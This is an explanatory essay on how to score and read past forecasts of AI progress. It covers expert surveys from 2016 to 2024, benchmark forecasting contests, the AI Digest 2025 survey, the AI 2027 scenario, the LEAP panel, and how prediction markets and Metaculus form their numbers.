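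The 2023 answers fit together badly in a third way. The survey's pooled forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years, or about 2050. By then, the same survey predicted, machines would probably have been outperforming people at *every* task for three years. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, and it is unlikely that many respondents tried to. They don't strictly contradict each other, though, since a machine could outperform human mathematicians without solving a problem that has defeated all of them.

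### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Forecasts of HLMI can't yet be scored, but forecasts of many narrower milestones can. The 2016 survey asked about 32 such milestones. In early 2023, Levermore graded the median answers of the respondents who had been asked to answer in years.

The survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of choosing to. Six and a half years had passed since the survey, so Levermore subtracted a year for that delay and used the probability researchers had given for each milestone within five and a half years. When five and a half years fell between two of their answers, Levermore used the lower probability. For example, if they had given a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, the forecast counted as 10%. Levermore then judged from public information whether an AI had reached each milestone.

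By this calculation, researchers had expected AI to reach about 9 of the 32 milestones, and it had reached 10. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. If the researchers had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times as soon, their score would have been 0.26 or worse.

Alexander graded the same list a few months later and reached a similar result. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. Only one, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, had fallen outside the range between the 10% and 90% dates. Researchers had been 90% sure it would happen by 2022. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year. Alexander concluded that the experts had neither underestimated progress nor overhyped it, and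 called their forecasts "just right".

This helps correct the common memory that nobody expected the language models of 2022 and 2023, but the score depends on a few borderline cases.

After readers challenged the first judgements, Levermore changed two of them. Beating the best human at the strategy game StarCraft II went from met to unmet, because DeepMind's system had beaten a top player only under conditions that handicapped him. Explaining the moves of a game-playing AI went from unmet to met, because ChatGPT could do it. The total met stayed at 10, but the Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21.

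All of that rise came from the second change. Researchers had given StarCraft a 50% chance, so its penalty is 0.25 whether or not the milestone was met. They had given the explanations a 10% chance, so changing that milestone from unmet to met raised its penalty from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 milestones, each such change moves the score by 0.025.

Several other judgements could be reversed in the same way. Alexander counted the school essay as met, but Levermore did not, because examples from early 2023 had earned poor marks. Translating as well as a fluent amateur was also a close call. If both count as met, the score becomes 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Alexander's tables are inconsistent about two other milestones, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video. The table for the 2016 survey lists both as done, but the table for the 2022 survey lists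 both as still to come. If neither counts, Levermore's score improves to 0.16. Levermore's 90% range for the number of milestones met was 7 to 15.

The survey's definition of feasibility also makes grading harder, because a milestone may be feasible even if no lab has tried to reach it. Angry Birds is probably an example. Leading labs have little reason to work on it, so the lack of a winning system is weak evidence that one was impossible. Levermore thought there was a 40–50% chance that labs would have reached two more milestones in games and laundry folding if they had tried. A grader who can see only published results will therefore tend to overstate how optimistic researchers were.

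A better test is now possible because 15 of the 32 median forecasts were for 2026, ten years after the survey. The other half of the sample gave explicit probabilities for that year, so graders no longer have to guess the values between two points.

### Right in total, wrong by subject

Even if all of Levermore's revised judgements are correct, they show only that researchers predicted the right number of milestones. The researchers were much less successful at predicting which ones AI would reach. Someone who knew in advance that AI would reach 10 of the 32, but not which 10, could have given every milestone a 31% chance and got the same score as the researchers, 0.21.

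AI reached four of the eight milestones that researchers had given at least a 50% chance, and six of the other 24. The success rate was twice as high in the first group, but a random choice of eight milestones would include four or more of the successes about one time in five. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones once, got a much worse score of 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. The evidence is no more than slight because there are so few milestones.

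Grouping the milestones by subject shows where the errors were. The expected numbers in this table come from drawing straight lines between the researchers' median answers, and the final column uses Levermore's revised judgements.

| Subject | Milestones | Expected by early 2023 | Met |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Games and robots | 10 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Writing, answering questions and code | 8 | 2.2 | 6 |
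| Everything else | 14 | 2.8 | 3 |

Researchers expected about twice as many successes in games and robotics as in language and code. Instead, language and code had six times as many as games and robotics. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the predicted total was almost exactly right.

A Brier score averages over milestones with equal weight, so beating people at Angry Birds counts as much as writing working computer code. The total was a good answer for someone in 2016 who only wanted to know the general pace of AI. But language and code mattered far more than the rest to a university, software company or government deciding what to prepare for, and the survey was badly wrong on both. Anyone scoring a survey for such a purpose should decide which milestones matter before looking at the results.

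Large language models account for most of the six successes in language and code, so researchers made something closer to one large mistake about that technology than several separate ones. Their accuracy on the total may owe a good deal to luck, because slow progress in games need not have offset fast progress in language.

### The same questions in 2022

If the researchers' good total in 2016 had come from real insight, researchers should have done about as well when the survey was repeated. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the questions in almost the same words between June and August 2022, closing about three months before ChatGPT came out.

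In 2023, Alexander counted nine milestones that had been reached, all earlier than the new median forecasts. Researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. They had expected the five milestones that Alexander credits to ChatGPT to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected tasks to be achieved had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order, and they had again expected Angry Birds to come first.

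AI had already reached some of the milestones by the time of the 2022 survey. An AI called Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but respondents expected that AI would not be good enough to win that tournament until 2027. They may have assumed that the question meant something harder, since people don't expect a survey about the future to ask about the past. But this wouldn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached after they answered.

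Alexander tries to explain why much the same kind of people did so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022. He begins with the old joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away. In his account, people without a worked-out view choose a number of years that sounds reasonable. They might say "six years" in any year to mean that a problem is hard but not hopeless. If AI masters a task in 2023, someone who said "six years" in 2016 looks prescient and someone who said it in 2022 looks foolish, even though neither knew anything about the task.

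The forecasts fit this fairly well. In 2022, half of the 32 medians were exactly five years away and another six were exactly ten. The typical forecast date moved three years later in the six years between the two surveys. It would have moved six years if people had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept their original dates.

Forecasters can have good reasons for moving a date back. If a breakthrough is equally likely in every future year, a forecaster should keep saying "ten years" until it happens. Researchers who expected AI to do a task by 2021 and saw no progress also had good reason to choose a later date. But neither reason justifies a five-year forecast for something AI has already done, or is about to do with methods already in use.

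The answers also changed less than one might expect after ChatGPT's release. When Grace's team repeated the 32 questions about specific tasks in late 2023, the pooled dates had moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them had moved later. Forecasts for AI in general changed much more over the same period. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier.

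### The open mathematics problem

The largest known miss comes from the December 2024 survey. Todd reports that its median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

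Respondents had expected to wait about 30 years, but the wait was less than two. It was even shorter by the survey's definition, which counts a task as feasible up to a year before a lab completes it. AI Impacts had not yet published the results in October 2025, but that doesn't weaken the record, because the date that matters is when people answered.

The surprise can be roughly estimated by assuming respondents thought an unsolved problem was equally likely to be solved in any year. A median of 30 years then implies about a 4% chance of a solution in the first 21 months, or 4.7 bits of surprisal. The Olympiad gold medal surprised superforecasters by a similar amount. The surprisal would be smaller if the pooled curve gave more weight to early dates.

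This was one question out of dozens, and people now quote it because the forecast was so far off, but it fits a pattern. In the 2023 survey, the forecast for the same milestone was about 2050, and for proving publishable new theorems it was about 2045. Both were among the six tasks, out of 39, that respondents expected to take more than ten years. Researchers as a group were most confident that AI would be slow in mathematics. Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, had also given the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

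### A quick opinion, honestly recorded

Respondents to the 2022 questionnaire were told that it would take about 15 minutes and were asked for their "current best guesses". They answered questions on several subjects, many of which they may never have considered before. Expertise in computer vision, for example, doesn't give someone a ready-made probability that AI will write a bestselling novel within twenty years.

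Some of their answers reflect this haste. In 2023, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell over time, as if an event could be likelier within ten years than within twenty, and the team had to discard these answers. Respondents also had little idea how much they disagreed. When asked how far their view of HLMI differed from the typical researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Yet in Adamczewski's merged results, a quarter of researchers gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

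AI Impacts grants that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable" and says people should treat them as rough estimates. It defends the surveys by arguing that every decision about AI relies on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. Alexander similarly argues against discarding the surveys, saying that a reader who adjusts them for some supposed bias is only substituting an even quicker guess.

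Even a quick opinion helps correct hindsight, because it can refute a claim about what researchers used to think. For example, the survey disproves the claim that no expert in 2016 imagined AI writing school essays by 2023. Comparing surveys can also show that opinion shifted, if the wording and framing of the questions stayed the same.

A survey is much weaker evidence of what researchers would have concluded after a week's thought, and weaker still of what the evidence at the time supported. When a forecaster has written out the reasons for a prediction that proves wrong, readers can find the faulty step, but a respondent who typed "30" into a box gave no reasoning to check. The miss on mathematics may mean that the evidence in December 2024 was misleading, or that few respondents had looked at it.

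Anyone quoting one of these surveys should therefore say who answered, what they were asked, and how likely they thought the outcome was. "In 2023, AI experts expected human-level AI in 2047" leaves out too much. A fair version would be: "In October 2023, 15% of the researchers invited answered a short survey. Their pooled forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116."

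## Reading forecasts registered in advance by panels and individuals

Unlike most survey respondents, people who register forecasts for later scoring often record their reasons and a full range of outcomes. Since 2021, several panels and individuals have done this for AI. They badly underestimated progress on two language benchmarks in 2021, came close on several others in 2025 and underestimated progress again in 2026. Readers often misread these records, usually by mistaking one kind of number for another.

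### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years, for a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. The 2022 tournament also used two of these benchmarks, MATH and MMLU.

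*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. Forecasters had expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it rose to 50.3%. They had expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on a video-recognition benchmark, but somewhat slower on the fourth benchmark, which tests how well image classifiers cope with deliberately altered pictures.

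Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, so they may have been less confident than their forecasts suggest. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that, without the limit, the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record. The group used a tool with no such limit to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile.

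The size of the forecasting error on MATH depended heavily on the deadline. The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva model, and Steinhardt says the result appeared on the day the forecasts resolved. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, dates it one day earlier and notes that the best published score before it was about 7%. If the deadline had been a week earlier, the same forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast for 2025 better shows how far the forecasters underestimated progress. They expected 52% by June of that year, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high at the time, and Minerva came within two points of it three years early.

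The evidence available in 2021 gave some reason for low forecasts. The benchmark's creators had written that scores were rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. The computer science students they tested scored only 40% to 90%, which made the problems look very hard. But Matthew Barnett pointed out in a comment on Cotra's article that the students had one hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand. A reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that the best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, but admitted to making this argument after the fact. Forecasters could have looked up the students' test conditions and the LAMBADA scores in 2021. Together, these justified a much wider range, but hardly a median of 50%.

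Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He had thought the MATH forecasts were aggressive, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. His suspicion is plausible, but he had no registered forecasts from other researchers to check it against.

### The Olympiad odds and Steinhardt's own forecasts

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky first stated their odds of an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano worked out how much credit each of them should get, using 8% as his own probability and 16% as Yudkowsky's. A gold medal by 2025 would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit. If no AI won gold by then, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. He invited Yudkowsky to state a higher number in advance if he wanted more credit. Yudkowsky did not,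 so the medal earned him one bit, even if people now remember him as more confident than 16%.

One bit of evidence would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's in a simple average of their views. A commenter called this update far too strong, given how little time either had spent on the question, and Christiano agreed that people could reasonably update much less. He had also warned that the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

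In a second, less often quoted prediction, Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Under his rule, the hardest problem was usually problem 6, and both systems that won gold in 2025 failed to solve it. Commenters had disagreed about whether solving the hardest problem or winning gold would be easier for an AI. One would have bet on the hardest problem, because some very hard problems can be solved by mechanical calculation. Another, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, correctly thought a gold medal was much more likely.

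In July 2022, after the Hypermind forecasters' poor first year, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He had also written down his reasons, so he could check whether they were correct. Most of the likely sources of improvement he had listed for MATH contributed. But he had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data, and he had overlooked that the next record-holder might have less specialised mathematical training than Minerva, as it did.

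The result also depended on the rules. A version of the record-setting system scored about ten points higher, but its developers had trained it on data that the rules excluded. Soon afterwards, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool for running code, but the tool counted as a calculator, which the rules banned.

Two accurate forecasts prove little about Steinhardt's skill, but his reasoning exposed a clear mistake in Hypermind's July 2022 forecast for MMLU, which had a median of 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing systems would give 74.2%, so the forecasters expected a lower score in a year than developers could have achieved that summer. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. A contestant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament commented that he had withdrawn from the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months, long before the public did. A public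 forecast can therefore be a fair record of what outsiders expected but poor evidence of what insiders knew.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a group that explains AI developments to the public, ran a larger exercise from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its survey had 421 respondents after filtering, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Most came through the group's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI describes them as mainly junior: 73% had some experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while the researchers in the 2023 expert survey gave it a 50% chance by 2047.

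The table compares the median forecasts with where things stood at the end of 2025. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified tests repairs to real software, Cybench tests hacking skills and OSWorld tests simple computer use.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
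|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The table's starting score is misleading for FrontierMath, the forecast that looks best. In late December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives rankings for 413 respondents, of whom 275, or two-thirds, answered after the announcement. For them, a score of 40% meant a rise of 16 points in a year, rather than the 38 points implied by the table. The same announcement raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%.

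The outcomes were also less certain than they look in the table. Epoch AI first compared the OSWorld forecast with a result of 66.3% and called it fairly close, but later corrected the result to 72.6%. The RE-Bench figure comes from a Google model tested on five of the seven problems. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic might have done better, but nobody had tested them.

About thirty people explained their forecasts for each question, and their reasons help explain the misses. On Cybench, many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. Others said the benchmark was hard and did not extrapolate from the trend in scores. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters argued that companies trained their models for exactly this kind of task and that scores rise quickly in the middle of the range. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is puzzled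 that scores did not rise further.

Respondents were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of cybersecurity risk from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same change for model autonomy. Both happened. They gave only a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which also happened. On a fourth question, about persuasion, OpenAI removed the category, so nobody could score it. Epoch AI says that the median forecaster "correctly surmised" two of the changes, but 60% and 65% are only mildly confident. The Brier score for the three is 0.26, slightly worse than for answering 50% each time. (Three questions are too few to conclude much from that.)

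### A stale starting figure

Revenue was the survey's most striking miss, with an outcome 1.9 times the median forecast. But the survey's starting point of $4.7 billion used an August figure for OpenAI, and the true total by the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. If the starting figure had been $6.4 billion, the same growth would have given about $22 billion. Actual revenue grew 4.8-fold. So roughly half of the error, measured in ratios, came from the old starting figure and half from underestimating growth. Blaming all of it on the forecasters' caution about AI therefore exaggerates that caution. Some respondents may also have misread the question, which asked for December's revenue multiplied by twelve, not the year's total. But of the 33 who gave reasons, nine clearly had the right measure in mind and only two had the wrong one.

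Cotra's account of her own forecast shows how easily people misdiagnose such errors. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that in December 2024 she predicted $17 billion. She had misread the question as asking for the year's total, which did come out very close to $17 billion, so at first the misreading seemed to excuse her. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the survey's own starting figure by a growth rate, in which case the misreading made no difference and her forecast was too low.

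Forecasters themselves can also supply outdated figures. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt attributes this to their not having taken Minerva into account.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The scenario contains many dated numbers but no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a tail probability or surprisal from it. The AI Futures Project instead grades it by pace. If the scenario places an event twelve months after publication and the event happens after sixteen, progress is running at 75% of the predicted pace.

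In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in a note added in July. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Todd notes that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, well above the scenario's $38 billion for the largest AI company.

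The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first and got 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They explain in a footnote to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* that they rejected this method because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less central. Their choice is reasonable, and it made their own scenario look less accurate.

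A drawing error affected the grade for time horizons. AI systems were progressing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the forecast's model in which coding is automated in 2027. But against the incorrectly drawn curve on the graph originally shared, they were progressing at only 0.66 times the forecast pace. A critic using the graph and a supporter using the model could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same measurements.

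In August, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. This is not strictly comparable with the February grade, because the update dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. It also reported that some of the scenario's political events had not happened. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a high priority by mid-2026.

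Such misses do not refute the scenario as a whole. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that he and his coauthors chose what they thought most likely on the main questions and then had to add details that were each unlikely. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs in the story end up with. A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its details is likely, since ten independent details with a 70% chance each have only about a 3% chance of all coming true.

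The date in the title causes the most confusion. In 2025 the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, or mode, for very advanced AI to arrive. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median comes after the mode. Suppose Ana gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 17% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and less in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is in 2029.

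Several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared the 2027 mode with later medians and reported that the authors had postponed their prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the figures that should be compared. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2028 for artificial general intelligence when the scenario came out and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's median went from 2031 to 2035. Both medians did move later, but Kokotajlo's moved by about two and a half years, not the nearly four that a comparison with 2027 suggests.

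### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. More than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer a new set of questions roughly every month. The Institute plans to run the panel until 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a panel's forecasts from late 2025. The panel's most striking miss so far was on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed.

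A reader pointed out that this apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was measured on only fifteen problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem will solve at least five of fifteen about one time in twenty, so a lucky high score is plausible when several companies are testing several models. Todd gives a higher figure for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight of the fifteen problems and is much harder to attribute to luck.

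The panel also expected much too little progress on FrontierMath. The best score passed the forecast of one member, Todd, a year early, and most of the other members had made lower forecasts than his. Todd had not expected a score of 97% until 2030, but the best system was close to that by September 2026.

The panel's time-horizon forecasts were less far off. In April and May 2026, members predicted the length of the longest software task that, by the end of the year, an AI would complete 80% of the time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median forecast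 was therefore already too low, and the result was close to the other two medians with seven months of the year left.

All of these forecasts ran to at least the end of 2026, so an early check can find only underestimates, as with the 2022 tournament's Olympiad question. A record score can only rise, so a forecast can prove too low before its deadline but not too high. Todd suspects that his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 will turn out too high, but nobody could have counted it as a miss in July. The AI Digest results don't have this problem, because every question had reached its deadline.

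#### Asking the same people again

LEAP can also show how individual members change their minds. Few people answered the researcher surveys more than once, but the Institute could match 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

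These are small changes for a period in which AI beat several of the panel's benchmark forecasts. About three-quarters of the 264 stayed within one point of their first answer. Of the rest, who moved by more than a point, 15% of the panel moved up and 11% moved down. Members may have thought that benchmark scores reveal little about AI's importance by 2040, or they may have been slow to reconsider.

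#### Forecasts of what the panel will say

In one question, the Institute gave LEAP members three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario. After readers objected, it corrected the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose that scenario.

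A forecaster's probability of rapid progress can differ widely from the share of the panel they expect to report it. Suppose Ben sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. He thinks that 80% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario if it came, and that 10% would choose it even if it didn't. He therefore forecasts a share of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. Ana also forecasts 24%, though she is certain that progress will not be rapid.

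The Institute had a good reason for the odd phrasing. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but they can count the panel's votes, so the forecast can be scored. However, nobody knows how many respondents answered the question as written, and at least one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread it. Asking each member for both their own probability and the panel vote they expected would have avoided this confusion.

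A later question added a condition to this method. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The Institute's headline gives 2050 as the date by which experts expect AGI, but this leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which linear interpolation between the two dates puts at about 2057. This figure is rough because it treats the group's medians as if one person had given them.

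### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by December. She started from the trend since 2019, when time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised that estimate to 24 because recent doublings might have been faster.

Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. No measurement had passed 24 hours, but given the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she found it implausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess was more than 100 hours. She doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure this, so the forecast may never get a precise result. In January, she had already written that her 80th percentile was too long for METR to measure accurately but was "probably around 40 hours".

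In December 2024, by contrast, she overestimated the results on almost every benchmark in the AI Digest survey. The exception was FrontierMath, on which OpenAI announced a score of 24% about a week after she answered. She still finished third. Lowering her 2026 forecast to allow for her optimism about 2025 would have made it less accurate.

In January she also registered ten predictions about specific tasks. She gave an 80% chance to each of five easier ones, such as planning a child's birthday party or solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, and 20% to each of five harder ones, such as planning a wedding for 100 guests. She checked them in mid-August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the Olympiad problem, and had probably produced a passable visual novel. She also thought it had met,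 in spirit, the harder prediction that it would write a publishable mathematics research paper from scratch. It was unclear whether AI could plan the party, and it was nowhere close to planning the wedding.

Cotra had the impression that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count alone gives weaker support for this. Her probabilities implied five successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August at a steady pace, and she counted three plus one arguable case. Her impression rests mostly on mathematics, where AI went far beyond what she had asked for. She acknowledged that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

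### What changed as forecasters learned to extrapolate

In 2021 forecasters had almost no past results on the MATH benchmark, so they relied on how hard the problems looked. By 2025 many benchmarks had a visible trend, and many forecasters extended it. To see whether extending the trend helped, one can divide the odds implied by each outcome by the odds implied by its forecast. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was perfect, and a ratio above 1 means it was too low.

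| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Ratio of odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH, 2021 contest | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.0 |
| MMLU, 2021 contest | 57.1% | 68% | 1.6 |
| FrontierMath, AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| OSWorld, AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 |
| Cybench, AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% | 33 |

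The AI Digest respondents had no miss as large as the one on MATH, and one of their errors was in the opposite direction. But their misses on OSWorld and Cybench were larger than the 2021 miss on MMLU, which had seemed shocking mainly because the forecasters' ranges were so narrow. Todd's miss on FrontierMath was the largest of all, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. His forecast covered a longer period than the others, and odds magnify differences near the top of a scale, but the miss still shows that forecasters had not solved the problem by 2025.

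Extrapolation replaced a vague question about difficulty with more definite questions about where to start and which stretch of the past to extend, but forecasters can still get those wrong. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend. Cotra faced the same choice a year later. Starting from five hours, doubling every six months gives 20 hours after a year and doubling every four months gives 40. She chose a median much closer to 20.

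Extending a trend can also make forecasts too high. The forecasters who expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified were extending a steep rise in scores towards a ceiling. Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested could together solve only 87% of the problems.

Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had started giving the recent trend more weight and thinking in ratios, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Cotra remembers several people whose judgement she respected telling her in January 2026 that her predictions for the year were probably somewhat too bullish.

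## Reading prediction markets and forecasting platforms

A single forecast records what someone believed on one date, but prediction markets and forecasting platforms keep collecting forecasts until a question closes and record when each one changed. This lets anyone look up what people expected a day or a year before a result. The hard parts are choosing which date to use and working out whether the number on that date actually reflected beliefs about AI.

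### How prices and pooled forecasts form

On Polymarket, people use real money to trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract costs 45 cents and Ana thinks the event has a 60% chance. She expects to gain 15 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. People who think the chance is below 45% sell, which pushes it down. The price settles where nobody with money to spare expects to profit from further trades, so it can serve as a rough probability. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) counted 435,672 markets that settled on the site between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, with $54.4 billion wagered. Kalshi also takes real money, while Manifold users bet a play currency called mana.

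Metaculus users enter a probability, or a range of dates or values, instead of buying shares as they would in a market. The site combines these entries into a community forecast that gives recent ones more weight. One user estimates that the number of new entries needed to shift this forecast noticeably is about the square root of the number of people who have already answered. For a question with 1,700 forecasters, that is about 40 new entries, so the community forecast can lag behind the news.

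### How accurate Metaculus has been on AI

In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Dillon (2021) looked at the 64 AI questions that had resolved by then. To avoid counting forecasts made when the answer was already obvious, Dillon used the community forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life.

Of these questions, 41 asked whether some development would happen by a certain date, usually within a few months. The median forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the questions were independent, a result that low had a 2.5% chance. But the outcomes, like the 2022 tournament's benchmark scores, probably had common causes. Using the 25th percentile of forecasters instead of the median raises the chance of 11 or fewer to 25%. Dillon concluded that there was weak evidence that people had expected too much progress.

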